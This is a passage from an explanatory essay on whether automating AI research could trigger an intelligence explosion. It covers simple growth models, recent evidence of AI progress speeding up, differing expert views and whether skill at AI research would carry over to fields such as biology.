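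Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a rise from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold today, but a steady trend would close the smaller gap much sooner. Naam doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, though he doesn't deny that AI will one day improve itself without people. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

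### A jump without an explosion

More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, explained why they are concerned in a paper of 28 September 2026. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on frontier AI R&D, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The researchers argue that this might compress years of progress into months or less, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

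Their definition of an intelligence explosion is easier to satisfy than that of Cunningham and colleagues, because it doesn't require growth to keep speeding up. A single large jump in research effort might be enough. In the unfavourable case above, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies research effort by 1,000, so progress is at first 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times as fast. It then slows as A rises. But if software currently improves 3-fold a year, under this model it would still make ten years of progress at the old rate in about seven months.

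That result assumes that research needs no extra compute. If fixed compute supplies half of the research input, the initial jump is only 1,000^0.3, or about 8-fold, and progress slows more steeply. Software would then improve 63-fold in about 19 months, which is nearly four years of progress at the old rate, and afterwards it would improve more slowly than it does now. In both cases λ is smaller than β, so someone could reject the fourth premise and still have reason to prepare for a year of very fast progress. The model also leaves out any limit on software efficiency, and such a limit could end the jump early.

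### Why new evidence has not settled the argument

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. METR has since studied Anthropic's internal data and found an acceleration from late 2025 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, as quoted by Noahpinion. The data are private, and METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can give different results from Epoch's public index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two by one of Anthropic's measurements, while outsiders estimated that it was on trend on the public index. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks. If so, both indexes may be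 right, and AI progress may be speeding up most in the skills that AI research uses.

Even if progress clearly accelerated, that would not show that the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger amount of further improvement, and the effects compound. AI R&D could pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress could also be rapid with a number below 1, for example because of heavy spending on chips.

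CSET reached a similar conclusion about expert disagreement. In January 2026 its report described participants who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others who expected a plateau short of human ability in at least some important areas. Their disagreement came partly from different pictures of how automation works. Besides the expanding pie, the report describes three:

- In an "explosion", AI speeds up research first by 20%, say, and later by 10, 100 and 1,000 times, overcoming each bottleneck as it goes.
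- In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the work, but the results are too small to drive further improvement.
- Under Amdahl's law, research remains limited by tasks that AI can't do, such as conceiving new research programmes.

The two cases look alike at first. If an AI fails at something simple, like using a mouse, one side sees a basic limitation and the other sees bad software that someone will soon fix. If AI automates a new task, the second side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest, while the first side replies that laboratories start with the tasks that are easy to score.

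The autumn of 2026 partly tested CSET's view that evidence would change few minds. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi describes how many people revised their forecasts after METR's report. He thinks they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own pace. Some of the disagreement seems to have been about whether to trust the companies, which outside inspection can settle. The rest seems to concern bottlenecks that no one has reached yet.

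### From AI research to other fields

Under the fifth premise, the best AI researcher becomes a superintelligence by the all-domain definition. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes that general superintelligence would arrive shortly after AI research is automated, though he calls this a natural inference and almost the default story of AI progress. He observes that the AI industry once set out to build general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research.

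There is a good argument that the best AI researcher would be, or would become, superintelligent. AI research is about making things that learn, so a better AI researcher can make a better learner of law or biology, whereas a biologist who gets better at biology gets no better at law. Cunningham and colleagues concede that a narrow system trying to improve on a benchmark might discover learning methods that need far fewer examples or that let AI models keep learning while in use. Either discovery would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

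The main objection is that an AI still needs relevant data to learn from. It can't become an excellent surgeon or diplomat from machine-learning experiments, because the problems that surgeons and diplomats face don't occur there. CSET calls the missing data "last-mile" data, and notes that AI companies have an advantage in collecting data on AI research but not on other people's work. The companies could conceivably automate all of their own R&D and still lack the data to use the results elsewhere. Some of the workshop's participants thought it self-evident that an AI so good at AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others thought that research skill would be far from sufficient.

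Cunningham and colleagues model the same possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes an AI 10% better at biology, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, its total improvement at biology never exceeds about 21%, even though AI software could improve a billionfold. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow capabilities than for broad ones. They describe a world in which computational chemistry produces new materials and old mathematical problems are solved, while messier fields progress slowly.

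CSET suggests that the speed of the change in a field such as biology would depend on sample efficiency, which is how much an AI learns from a given amount of data, and on how far the field relies on serial experimentation, in which each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. Suppose a question about ageing in mice takes a human team six years to answer, through 24 three-month experiments run one after another. An AI that thinks instantly but learns no more from each experiment than people do would still need about six years, while an AI that could reach the answer in eight experiments would need two. Simulations and automated laboratories might shorten the trials, but their feasibility varies by field.

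Some forecasts allow little for such delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also published by Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human research labour will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The paper by Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors is more cautious. According to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), it describes the wider consequences as uncertain, partly because a breakthrough may have to wait for supply chains. Supply chains limit the use of a discovery more than the discovery itself. If an AI designed a better battery than any team of chemists could, it would already be superhuman at chemistry, even if no factory could build the battery for years.

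The AI that beats every machine-learning team but no biologists would therefore probably catch up with the biologists eventually. Its successors could learn from the biologists' data and, if they had access to laboratories, run their own experiments. The argument does not guarantee that this would take months rather than decades. CSET recommends measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI R&D becomes more automated. Evaluators could give each new generation of AI the results of the same twenty unpublished biology experiments and ask it to predict the next ten. If the predictions improved as quickly across generations as the AI's machine-learning results, that would be strong evidence for the fifth premise. The laboratory would still need its biologists if the machine-learning results improved greatly but the predictions hardly improved.
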